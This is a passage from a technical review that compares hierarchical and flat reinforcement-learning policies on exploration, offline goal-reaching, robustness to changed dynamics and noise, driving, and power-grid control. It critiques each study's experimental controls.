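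Nachum and colleagues tested four possible reasons for the advantage of hierarchy. Two concern time. A high-level policy that decides once every 10 steps has a shorter task, so credit for a reward has to pass back through fewer decisions. It also explores by keeping each choice for several steps. A robot that steps a metre forwards or backwards at random is typically about 10 metres from its start after 100 steps, but if it keeps each random direction for 10 steps, the typical distance is 32 metres. The other two reasons concern what the high level chooses. Positions may be easier to learn about than joint torques, and trying random positions may lead to more useful places than trying random torques.

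One experiment separated the effects of training and exploration by splitting HIRO's 10-step interval into two settings, one for the transitions used in training and one for how long the agent kept each subgoal while collecting data. For training, any interval longer than one step was enough, but using more than one step was crucial in AntMaze and AntPush. Keeping subgoals for longer during exploration made no difference in AntMaze and tended to help in the other three tasks. Even a version that chose a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, so the longer time scale could not explain all of the advantage of hierarchy.

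Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If HIRO's advantage came from learning about positions, the shadow agent should have failed, because it had to learn about torques. It matched HIRO on every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. It needed multi-step rewards, meaning that it added up the rewards it had received over three steps before relying on its own estimate of the rest. Multi-step rewards were not enough for a flat agent trained only on its own experience.

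The shadow agent still needed a hierarchy to collect its data, so Nachum and colleagues also built two methods of exploring without one. In the first, two flat agents took turns at random, one pursuing the task and the other walking to randomly drawn positions. In the second, five flat agents took turns, all pursuing the task. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, but the first fell short on AntBlockMaze and the second on AntPush. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

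This is convincing for the ant tasks, with two reservations. First, HIRO explored in a space of floor positions, which the researchers chose as subgoals because they suited the tasks. Second, both flat methods kept separate networks for their separate agents. Merging these into one network made the results worse, as it did for HIRO, so some of the benefit came from dividing up the learning. Nachum and colleagues also point out that they tested only a few kinds of hierarchy and did not test transfer.

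### Better exploration or better credit assignment

de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found a benefit that exploration does not explain. They used small grid worlds and stored values in tables, so that an agent could not generalise from one square to another. When a hierarchical agent reaches a square, it can pretend that this square was its subgoal several moves earlier, and update the earlier square's value directly. The flat methods in the comparison pass values back move by move, and they cut the chain whenever the agent made a move that its current policy would not make.

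In one test, a flat policy collected the training data for all the agents, and every agent could pass rewards back equally far. The hierarchical agents still learned better policies, but the flat agents that passed rewards back the farthest were competitive throughout, especially in the smaller worlds. De Vries and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the effect of passing rewards back from the effect of stitching together many policies that each handle part of the task.

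The hierarchical agents sometimes explored worse than the flat agents. On a 20-by-20 grid, with one choice of settings, a flat agent took about 3,100 steps on average to find the reward for the first time, and a three-level agent took about 8,000. The lower levels quickly became good at reaching subgoals while the top level was still choosing them at random, so the agent travelled efficiently to places that did not help it find the reward.

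A much larger experiment supports the exploration account. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of turns. The high-level policy sets weights on five rewards, which are for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The low-level policy then maximises the weighted sum for 1 to 128 steps. After 40 billion steps, this agent had a higher return than flat agents and an earlier hierarchical method that could pursue only one reward at a time. It learned more slowly at first and overtook them after about 5 billion steps, although reviewers often give faster learning as a reason to use a hierarchy.

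Matthews and colleagues then varied the high-level policy's discount factor to test whether the hierarchy's advantage came from looking further ahead. A discount factor of $\gamma$ gives weight to roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The hierarchy with a high-level discount near 0.99 (about 100 steps) still beat a flat agent with a discount of 0.9995 (about 2,000 steps), so the advantage didn't come from long foresight at the high level. However, the low-level policy kept a discount of 0.999 throughout, so part of the agent always looked about 1,000 steps ahead.

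Their preferred explanation is that the hierarchy automatically tunes bonus rewards during the game. Flat agents with a fixed bonus for going back up a level also learned to revisit earlier levels, which flat agents without the bonus rarely did. They did not try every combination of fixed bonuses, which would have taken 81 settings with five seeds each, and most runs needed over 10 billion steps. A better-tuned flat agent might therefore have closed some of the gap.

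### When there is nothing to explore

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data, so better exploration cannot explain why hierarchies have done very well there. Zhou and Kao (2025) looked for the reason in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*. They tested HIQL, a leading hierarchical method, on antmaze-large-navigate, a task in which a simulated ant has to reach distant points in a large maze. HIQL succeeded in 90% of attempts and a plain flat policy in 16%, although both learned values in the same way.

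One explanation concerns the ratio of signal to noise. Both methods learn a value function $V(s,g)$, which estimates how good it is to be in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. If every step costs 1 until the agent arrives, the value of being $d$ steps from the goal is

$$V = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The policy then learns by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\alpha A}$, where the advantage $A$ is how much the action improves the agent's position. When the goal is 500 steps away and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values after a step towards the goal and a step away from it are both near −99 and differ by only 0.013. A neural network's errors can easily be larger than this difference.

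HIQL splits this into two easier comparisons. The high-level policy compares subgoals about 25 steps away, and the low-level policy compares single actions by how well they lead to a subgoal. The table shows the gap between a good choice and an equally large move in the wrong direction. It also shows how much more weight the good choice gets in imitation with $\alpha = 3$, the setting Zhou and Kao used.

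| Comparison | Gap in value | Weight of good choice relative to bad |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, goal 500 steps away | 0.013 | 1.04 |
| Subgoals 25 steps away, goal 500 steps away | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Single actions, subgoal 25 steps away | 1.56 | about 100 |

Even with a perfect value function, a flat policy trained this way would copy good and bad actions almost equally when the goal is far away. Errors in the value function make this worse.

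If this were the whole explanation, a flat policy that judged its actions by nearby subgoals should match HIQL. Zhou and Kao built such a policy. During training, a high-level policy proposed subgoals, and the flat policy learned which actions were good for reaching them. It succeeded in 55% of attempts, closing a little over half of the gap between 16% and 90%.

They traced the rest to how subgoals were chosen in training. Their flat policy trained on subgoals that the high-level policy had imagined, whereas HIQL's low-level policy trained on places that the recorded ant reached a few steps later. An ant wandering through a maze rarely takes a route close to the shortest one to a point 500 steps away, but most short stretches of its path are decent examples of how to get from one end to the other. The recorded actions are therefore much better examples for nearby goals than for distant or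 imagined ones.

### A flat policy with a hierarchical teacher

Both explanations concern what the policies learn from, so a flat policy should be able to benefit too. Zhou and Kao's method, SAW, trains one in three stages. It learns the value function, and then a policy $\pi^{\text{sub}}$ that reaches nearby subgoals, much like HIQL's low level. Finally it trains a flat policy $\pi$ to maximise

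$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha A(s,a,g)}\log \pi(a|s,g) - e^{\beta A(s,w,g)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,g)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{sub}}(\cdot|s,w)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the weighted imitation that the plain flat policy uses. In the second, $w$ is a state that the recorded agent reached a little later, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the flat policy's choice of action differs from what $\pi^{\text{sub}}$ would do to reach $w$. The factor in front is largest for subgoals that bring the agent closer to its final goal, so the flat policy mostly imitates $\pi^{\text{sub}}$ on those subgoals. SAW takes its subgoals from the recordings, so it doesn't have to learn to generate them. After training, only $\pi$ runs, and it maps the state and the final goal directly to an action.

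Zhou and Kao tested SAW on 20 datasets from OGBench, a standard benchmark for this kind of learning, with five goals for each dataset. The table gives success rates for some of the datasets. "Plain flat" is the method above that reached 16%.

| Task | Plain flat | Best earlier flat method | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 16% | 65% | 73% |
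| Humanoid, large maze | 2% | 24% | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 36% | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers and buttons | 42% | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 5% | 84% | 53% | 82% |
| Robot arm, drawers and buttons, from images | 25% | 25% | 49% | 47% |

SAW beat HIQL on 14 of the 20 datasets and was 1 to 3 percentage points behind on the other 6. Its biggest success was in the giant humanoid maze, where a task can take 3,000 steps.

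In the large ant maze, an earlier flat method that learns values differently, through contrastive learning, already reached 83%. The gap between 16% and 90% therefore reflects a weak flat baseline at least as much as the value of a hierarchy. But in the giant mazes, where the signal-to-noise argument predicts the most trouble, the earlier flat methods fell far behind HIQL on both robots. With the robot arm and two cubes, even the plain flat policy did much better than the hierarchy.

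Besides adding one term to the plain flat policy, SAW uses network layers modelled on HIQL's, which Zhou and Kao found critical for the ant and humanoid, and different value-learning settings for a task with a single cube. In their ablations, though, most of the improvement on the long tasks came from imitating $\pi^{\text{sub}}$. On those tasks the hierarchy is useful during training, but the trained robot doesn't need it.

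### Where hierarchies stay ahead

All the maze datasets in that comparison contain long recordings that cross much of the maze. OGBench also has "stitch" datasets, whose short recordings an agent has to join together, and these are harder for SAW. Zhou and Kao themselves expect a method that generates its own subgoals to do better when the recordings contain mostly poor routes.

In *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning*, Koirala and Fleming (2025) tested another flattened hierarchy on data that included stitch datasets. They trained one network to do the work of both levels, then trained it to produce in one step the action that the two-step process would have chosen. Across 16 maze datasets, the flat policy succeeded in an average of 54.4% of attempts and HIQL in 50.9%.

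The flat policy did better in the eight mazes with a simple moving point, averaging 55% to HIQL's 40%, but HIQL led by 62% to 54% in the eight with an ant, which also has to control its legs. HIQL's lead in the ant mazes was widest on the short recordings in the stitch data, at 94% to 84% in the medium maze and 67% to 40% in the large one. So, at least with this method, the claim that a flat policy can match a hierarchy holds well for long recordings and less well for short ones.

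Work from 2026 hasn't settled the matter, partly because most of it tries to improve hierarchies and compares them with ordinary flat policies. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie et al., 2026) gives another reason a hierarchy could help offline. If the low-level policy learns "go to the corner directly ahead" instead of "go to corner A", it can learn from every corner in the data. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, a hierarchy based on this idea succeeded in 32% of attempts, compared with 7% for HIQL and none for a flat policy. In the giant humanoid maze with long recordings, the figures were 49%, 22% and 1%. The new hierarchy also beat HIQL by 50% to 2% on the task with two cubes. The flat policy had no hierarchical teacher, so these results show that the idea improves a hierarchy, but they don't rule out that a flat policy could learn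 the same thing.

The choice of subgoals does not always limit a hierarchy's performance. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave both levels of HIQL policies that can represent several good choices at once. This clearly helped the moving point but did not consistently help the ant or the humanoid, probably because their main difficulty was walking.

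*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) shows that, for agents that plan by searching through the predictions of a learned model, the advantage of hierarchy does not come from having more parameters. In the longer version of a pushing task, a hierarchy with 94 million parameters succeeded in 61% of attempts, while flat models with 44 million and 98 million succeeded in 17% and 15%, respectively. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) also reports an advantage for hierarchy, in robots with vision-language planners.

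### What success rates say about robustness

These experiments test agents in the same simulated worlds that supplied their training data. They don't push the simulated ant, add weight to it or shift its sensors, so a high success rate is little direct evidence of robustness. This literature also uses "robust" in other senses. Wibault and colleagues, for example, ask whether hierarchy makes learning more robust to poor recorded data.

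The experiments closest to testing a disturbance use mazes with teleporters, where the outcome of a move is partly random. On each of the four such datasets in Koirala and Fleming's results, at least one ordinary flat method beat HIQL, by 3 to 27 percentage points. HIQL tends to overestimate the value of decisions that had lucky outcomes, but the plain flat policy learns values in the same way and still beat HIQL on three of the four datasets. Either something else makes the hierarchy perform worse, or the overestimates do more damage when a high-level policy uses them to choose subgoals. The teleporters were also present in training, so the mazes test how well an agent handles familiar randomness rather than a change in its environment.

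*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that in most hierarchies the low-level policy follows even a bad subgoal, because it isn't given the final goal. This weakness could matter more under disturbances. A flattened policy like SAW is given the final goal, but it is unclear whether this helps it recover from a shove, because it learned its actions by imitating a policy that was given only subgoals.

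These results affect which flat policy to use in a robustness test. If random shoves cut a hierarchy's success rate from 90% to 45% and a plain flat policy's from 16% to 8%, the hierarchy would still be far ahead, but both would have lost half of their successes, and the hierarchy's lead might come entirely from better training. A flat policy that starts near 90%, as SAW does in the large ant maze, would be a much more informative comparison.

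## Experiments with disturbances and changed dynamics

Researchers have tested hierarchical policies under disturbances, changed dynamics and corrupted observations, and on unfamiliar tasks, but have rarely compared them with a flat policy that had the same information and training.

### Skills trained for the worst case

Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, trained options to tolerate changed dynamics. They used a robust Markov decision process, with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible models, for example of robot arms with different lengths. The method alternates between two steps. The first estimates how good the current options are, using the error

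$$\delta = r + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

This is the usual error for learning a value function $V$, except that the next state $s'$ comes from whichever model gives the lowest expected future value. The second step adjusts the options, and the rule for choosing between them, to raise this pessimistic value. The agent practises in only one ordinary model, and the other models are used only in the calculation. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the process converges, though not necessarily to the best options.

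The experiment used CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps. All agents trained with a 0.5-metre pole. The robust version also accounted for five lengths drawn from between 0.5 and 5 metres. The tests covered that whole range, with 100 episodes at each length.

In the first experiment, the worst-case calculation was unnecessary because two ordinary options, trained only on the half-metre pole, also balanced all the longer poles. Mankowitz and colleagues had not expected this, and they traced it to the options' simplicity. One option always pushed left and the other always pushed right, and a straight line through the space of pole angles and angular speeds determined which one ran. A longer pole moves a little differently, but its angle and speed usually stay on the same side of the line, so the chosen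 option still pushes the cart in the correct direction.

The hierarchy was also unnecessary, because a flat policy can push right on one side of the line and left on the other. The flat agent in this experiment failed at every pole length because its designers allowed it only a fixed probability of pushing left, regardless of the pole's state. Each option had the same restriction, but the choice between options could depend on the pole's state.

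The second experiment used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It had to learn both CartPole and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm swings itself upwards. The ordinary network kept getting better at one task and worse at the other. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a version with a separate output layer, which they call an option, for each task. This version learned both tasks, but its performance fell when they changed the pole length or the arm's mass, especially in CartPole. With the worst-case calculation added, the network solved both tasks across the tested range.

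The robustness came from the worst-case objective, since that was the main difference between the last two networks. The separate output layers only made it possible to learn two tasks at once. They hardly form a hierarchy, because each "option" lasts a whole episode and the task determines which one runs. The only flat agent was the ordinary DQN. Mankowitz and colleagues cite an existing flat DQN with the worst-case calculation but did not include it in the comparison. The test range was also nearly the same as the range that the robust agent had prepared for, so the experiment gives little evidence about unforeseen changes.

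### Limiting the worst tenth of outcomes

Training for the worst model can make a robot overcautious if that model is very unlikely. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, therefore gave each model a probability. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of runs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 runs, it is the average of the ten largest losses. Their method, OC3, minimises the average loss $C$ over all runs while keeping the CVaR below a limit $\zeta$:

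$$\min \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le \zeta.$$

OC3 enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, as in constrained training. It keeps a running total $C$ of each run's loss and learns a threshold $v$ above which a run counts as bad. A run that ends above the threshold gets a penalty of $\lambda(C - v)/\epsilon$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $v$ is 100, a run with a loss of 120 gets a penalty of 100, and a run with a loss of 90 gets none. The derivation assumes that the uncertain parameters vary independently from state to state, which is a simplification, since a robot's mass, for example, is the same in every state.

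Hiraoka and colleagues used three simulated robots and varied properties such as torso mass and ground friction. Each task had two versions, one in which the properties varied continuously and one in which each property had a common value with 90% probability and a rare value with 10% probability. They compared OC3 with options trained for the average case, for the worst model and for the worst tenth of runs, with 36 training runs per method. In each of the six environments, they set the limit $\zeta$ to the best CVaR that any other method achieved, and OC3 met it in at least 35 of 36 runs. OC3 did better in bad cases than the options trained for the average case, and better on average than the other two methods.

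One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, had to get past a block. Options trained for the average case made it run with its torso bent far forward, which helped it jump over the block on ordinary ground but made it slip and fall on the rare slippery ground. With OC3 the hopper stayed upright. On ordinary ground it hopped onto the block and slid across. On slippery ground it stopped in front of the block, so it didn't fall, but it didn't get past the block either.

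Hiraoka and colleagues also changed the distribution of the properties after training. OC3 did better than the average-case options when the new range was wide.

We can't tell from these results whether a flat policy would have done worse, because every method in the comparison used options. In one version of the task with a two-legged running robot, OC3 learned one option for running and another, used mainly under rare conditions, for steadying the body. This division could plausibly make a robot more robust. Flat policies trained with CVaR already existed, and Hiraoka and colleagues point out that their own framework with a single option is a flat policy, so they could have tested one by setting the number of options to one.

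Some later work on robust options changed the task instead of the dynamics. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, trained a small simulated racing car with one skill for each of five kinds of track segment. During training, an adversary picks the next segment whenever the car finishes one. The value of finishing in state $s$ is then

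$$V(s) = \min_{\sigma'} V(s, \sigma'),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the next segment. (The full version also converts the car's position to the new segment's coordinates.) A skill trained only to reach the end of its segment may leave the car close to a wall and facing it. With this objective, the skill learns to finish facing straight ahead, because even the hardest next segment is then manageable.

This is a trained counterpart of the hand-over condition, but it comes without a proof. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that their skills outperformed earlier methods on the car and on a room-navigation task. The car's dynamics did not change, and the track set the order of the skills, so there was no high-level policy to test. No one seems to have run the experiment that has been the obvious next step since 2018, which is to compare robust options with an equally robust flat policy under changed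 dynamics.

### Dropping a subgoal when the world changes

A random event can make a subgoal pointless while the low-level policy is still pursuing it. In *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022) give the example of a ship that has to pass a drawbridge with irregular opening times. They started from HiTS, an existing method in which the high-level policy chooses a subgoal and the time for reaching it. HiTS doesn't revise a subgoal before it ends.

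In the modified method, the high-level policy proposes a new subgoal at every step and compares it with the current one. The policy adds random noise to its choices to explore, so two proposals could differ by chance. The method therefore reuses the noise from the current subgoal, so that any difference comes from what has happened since that subgoal was chosen.

The comparison has two versions. The first switches to the new subgoal if its estimated value exceeds the current one's by more than half the standard deviation of the values of earlier choices. This is close to the interruption rule from the theory of options, with a margin for errors in the estimates. The second version converts each subgoal to a velocity by dividing the remaining displacement by the remaining time, and switches if the two velocities differ by more than their average speed. If both subgoals require the same speed,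 the robot switches when their directions differ by more than 60 degrees. This version doesn't use values, so the interruption theorem doesn't apply to it.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also had to change how the high level discounts the future. Hierarchies usually discount once per high-level decision, so a policy that controls how long its decisions last has an incentive to decide more often, which makes a future accident count for less without making it less likely. If an accident is 100 steps away and the discount factor is 0.97, the accident has a weight of $0.97^2$, or 0.94, with two decisions of 50 steps each, but only $0.97^{20}$, or 0.54, with twenty decisions of five steps each. Discounting by elapsed time removes this incentive.

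Both versions were tested in seven simulated environments. Five were existing deterministic tasks. The other two added random events to existing tasks: a drawbridge opened at step 400, 500 or 600, and moving platforms could freeze for a while without warning. Emergency termination had a higher success rate than HiTS in four environments, including both random ones, and brought no gain in the other three. Its success rate was nearly perfect in the deterministic drawbridge task, so the ability to drop a subgoal can help even when nothing unexpected happens. The new discounting alone made no consistent difference.

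The timing of the interruptions suggests the mechanism works as intended. In 500 episodes with each of five trained models, many interruptions came within 100 steps of the drawbridge starting to open. The bridge takes 63 steps to open far enough for the ship, so an immediate reaction would have been useless. Interruptions on the platforms were more spread out, because a frozen platform does not always require a new plan straight away.

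The paper says the method combines the fast training of hierarchies with the quick reactions of flat agents, but it compares the method only with HiTS and a variant of HiTS, and not with a flat agent in any of the seven environments. The random events also occurred during training, so the agents had already experienced this kind of randomness. The experiment is good evidence that rigid commitment to subgoals worsens a hierarchy's performance and that much of this loss is avoidable.

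### Noisy observations

Very few studies directly compare hierarchical and flat policies under sensor noise, and even fewer compare them when an adversary chooses the sensor readings. Most of the evidence comes from studies that test only one kind of policy.

Flat policies can be fragile. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) added noise to a single sensor after training. The performance of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard flat method, fell rapidly, even though that sensor carried no useful information for the task. A second SAC agent, trained with noise on the same sensor, learned to ignore it and performed better under the noise. So a change in training gave a flat policy some of the robustness that people might hope to get from a hierarchy.

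Training with noise doesn't always help. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained SAC agents with noisy observations on harder tasks, including four-legged running and humanoid walking, and even mild noise greatly reduced their final performance. The same noise can do more damage during training than during testing because it disrupts learning. The two results are compatible because an agent can learn to ignore one useless sensor, but not the sensors a humanoid needs for balance.

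Agents that rely on high-level observations can fail because of a single false one. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that track their progress through a task with a small state machine, which advances when they observe certain events. In one environment, 30% noise in these observations lowered the success rate by less than 4%. But a false event at the wrong moment can put the state machine in the wrong stage. The agent then pursues the wrong objective and fails even if every later observation is correct. This is an extreme case of a bad subgoal outlasting the faulty reading that caused it. The study compared the agents with their own noise-free performance, not with flat agents.

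A planner with a model of where its observations are unreliable can sometimes avoid those places. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) describes an agent that groups the squares of a grid into rooms and plans routes between rooms. If one room has noisy observations, the agent prefers a longer route around it because its planning objective includes a term that penalises ambiguous observations. A flat planner can have the same term.

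In some papers, "noise" refers to errors in what a policy learns from, rather than in its sensor readings. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that a hierarchical policy resisted noise better than its baselines, but the noise was in the human-like demonstrations used for training, and the test runs were clean. In the toy example of *HIQL* (2023), the noise is in the learned value function. Learning from imperfect information is a different ability from acting on a wrong sensor reading.

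### New speeds and new mazes

*On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison in simulated locomotion. It tests two published agents that learn from camera images, the hierarchical Director and the flat DreamerV3. Both learn a model of the world and train their policies inside it. Director's high-level policy sets a new goal every eight steps.

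In one test, a two-legged robot trained to walk at speeds between 1 and 3, then had to match speeds from 0 to 8. A four-legged robot trained at speeds between 0.5 and 1.5, then had to match speeds from 0 to 5. The hierarchical and flat policies both did well near the training speeds, but the hierarchical policy consistently earned more reward outside each robot's training range.

In another test, the four-legged robot learned to reach a green ball in a square room and then had to do so in larger and more complicated spaces. The table shows how many balls it reached in 3,000 steps in the two rooms, and the share of attempts in which it reached a fixed ball in the two mazes.

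| | Training room (5×5) | Larger room (9×9) | L-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 12 | 3 | 90% | 0% |
| Hierarchy | 29.5 | 14 | 100% | 60% |

The gap in the training room is surprising because the two agents had earned similar returns there during training. However, the reward, which both agents received as an input, behaved differently in the test. In training, it rose as the robot approached the ball, so the agents could use it to find the ball. In the test, it stayed at −8 until the robot touched the ball. Cristea-Platon and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy had learned to rely more on the camera. The test therefore removed a useful signal as well as changing the space, so it was partly a test of corrupted observations.

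The larger room's sides are 1.8 times as long as the smaller room's, so a robot that moved equally efficiently in both would reach about 56% as many balls in the larger one. That would be roughly 16 for the hierarchy and 7 for the flat agent. The hierarchy came close, with 14, but the flat agent reached only 3.

Both agents received the same information and controlled the same joints, but the flat agent repeated every action for two steps and the hierarchy did not. Each agent also kept most of its own default settings, and Director's high-level policy receives a bonus for exploring. The hierarchy kept its advantage when the researchers varied how often it set goals, so the advantage doesn't depend on holding each goal for exactly eight steps. This is reasonable evidence that hierarchies can cope better with unfamiliar tasks, the one case where theory also favours them, but the exploration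 bonus or another difference between the agents could explain part of the advantage.

*Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found an even larger gap. A flat and a hierarchical agent both had nearly perfect success at fetching an item in a simple room. With more items in the room, the flat agent's success rate fell to 29%, while the hierarchical agent still succeeded in 94% of attempts. The flat agent also lost much more when the researchers removed a wall to make a bigger room. The hierarchical agent could recover from failure by calling the same skill repeatedly until it worked. But its lower level had already learned to find named items, which gave it a head start over the flat agent.

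### Search and rescue

Extra information can make a hierarchy seem more beneficial than it is. In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026) simulated two drones and two ground robots searching for victims in a disaster area with changing hazards. Across five scenarios, a flat system rescued 55–62% of victims, a plain hierarchy rescued 65–70%, and a hierarchy that also received instructions from a human operator rescued 88–92%. A language model turned the operator's words, such as a warning about a chemical spill, into guidance for the high-level policy.

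The operator's instructions accounted for more of the improvement than the hierarchy did. Using the midpoint of each range, the hierarchy added about 9 percentage points and the instructions more than 20. Only the comparison between the flat system and the plain hierarchy is close to a controlled one, since neither had instructions and each trained for 2,000 episodes, but their learning algorithms may have differed. The hazards were also present during training, so even this comparison measures performance in a difficult but familiar environment.

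Two other comparisons have similar limits. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a hierarchy found its target in 50.9% of searches, compared with 28.7% for flat SAC, but both figures come from the training runs. *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (2023) compared its hierarchy with a flat network that had as many weights, but the flat network never learned to balance the simulated robot, so it can't serve as a baseline for recovery from pushes.

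### Driving in traffic

In a driving simulator, a flat policy had the fewest collisions. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy in which a high-level policy plans a path about once a second and a low-level policy steers and accelerates ten times a second. They also tested it with a safety mechanism that estimates the risk of the planned path. If the risk is too high, the mechanism searches for a safer path or moves the controls towards those of a cautious rule-based driver.

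All the policies trained for 2,000 episodes in simulated three-lane traffic. Jin and colleagues then tested them there and in traffic from HighD, a dataset of real motorway driving. The HighD traffic was new to the policies but less dense than the simulated traffic. The table includes the flat policy, trained with a standard method, PPO, and two of the earlier hierarchies from the comparison.

| | Collision rate, simulated traffic | Mean speed (m/s) | Collision rate, HighD | Mean speed (m/s) |
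|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat PPO | 0.01% | 8.9 | 0.02% | 10.2 |
| Learned high level, rule-based low level | 0.33% | 10.4 | 0.20% | 13.1 |
| RL-PTA (both levels learned, one timescale) | 0.10% | 11.2 | 0.05% | 15.0 |
| Jin and colleagues' hierarchy | 0.07% | 12.7 | 0.05% | 16.2 |
| The same with the safety mechanism | 0.03% | 12.6 | 0.02% | 16.1 |

All seven hierarchical versions in the full comparison had a higher collision rate than the flat policy in simulated traffic. Jin and colleagues call the flat policy over-conservative and leave it out when they calculate how much their method improves safety. Their description is fair, because the flat policy drove slowly and changed lanes only about once per episode, compared with eight times for their hierarchy. A car that stays in its lane behind slower traffic has fewer chances to collide. But the flat policy was still safer in this comparison,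 and the hierarchy earned its higher reward by driving faster and more smoothly. A comparison at equal speeds would show whether the hierarchy is inherently more dangerous or collides more only because it drives faster.

The move to HighD didn't show a clear difference between the flat and hierarchical policies. The flat policy's collision rate rose from 0.01% to 0.02% while the rates of all the hierarchies fell, but these differences are too small to show that the hierarchies adapted better. The paper also doesn't define the collision rate. It can't be the share of the 100 test episodes with a collision, because a single collision would make that share 1%.

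The flat policy controlled the same steering and acceleration as the low level of the hierarchy and trained for the same number of episodes. However, it used a different learning algorithm and was still earning much less reward than the hierarchies when training ended. The reward included a penalty for the risk of the planned path, and Jin and colleagues don't explain how this applied to a policy that plans no path. The safety mechanism more than halved the hierarchy's collision rate in both kinds of traffic with almost no loss of speed, but they did not try a similar mechanism on the flat policy.

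## Experiments that separate hierarchy from safety enforcement

A few studies come closer to the four-arm test than the driving experiments did. Two of them, one on power grids and one on a robot in a maze, address the question most directly.

### Keeping a power grid within its limits

A power line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags towards the ground. Its loading is the current divided by that limit, so a line at 1.0 is at its limit. Operators can't choose which line the power takes, and if a line drops out, its power moves to the others. Suppose three identical parallel lines each have a loading of 0.7. If one fails, the other two share its power and their loading rises to 1.05. If another fails, the last would have to carry 2.1 times its limit. Failures that spread like this can cause a blackout.

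*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two cheap ways to relieve an overloaded line. Operators can disconnect or reconnect a line, or they can rearrange the connections inside a substation, which is more flexible but harder to optimise. Researchers test both in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE that advances in five-minute steps.

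An overload in Grid2Op does not end the run immediately. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) describes a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, where a line disconnects at once if its loading exceeds 1.5. If the overload is smaller, the controller has two steps to fix it before the line disconnects for the rest of the run. The run ends when the grid can no longer supply all its customers, or when a generator or part of the grid gets cut off.

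In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained controllers on this small grid. In the hierarchical version, a learned high-level policy proposes an action and a shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line exceeds the limit in the simulation, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing. Malik compared four arms: a flat policy, the shield without the hierarchy, the hierarchy without the shield, and the two together.

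In the first of two main tests, a line on the small grid failed and the controller had to keep the grid running for up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. In the second, the controllers ran a larger grid they had not trained on, again for up to 200 steps. Peak loading in the table is the highest loading of any line during a run, averaged over runs.

| | Outages: steps survived | Outages: peak loading | Outages: vetoes per run | Large grid: peak loading | Large grid: vetoes per run |
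|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield without hierarchy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy without shield | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the large grid, all four arms survived all 200 steps.

### What the grid results support

In the large-grid test, the flat policy did almost as well as the full system, with a peak loading of 0.88 compared with 0.87, and the hierarchy without the shield came closest to the limit. These results are evidence against Malik's conclusion that hierarchical decomposition is "not an optimization trick, but a necessity" for reliable grid control.

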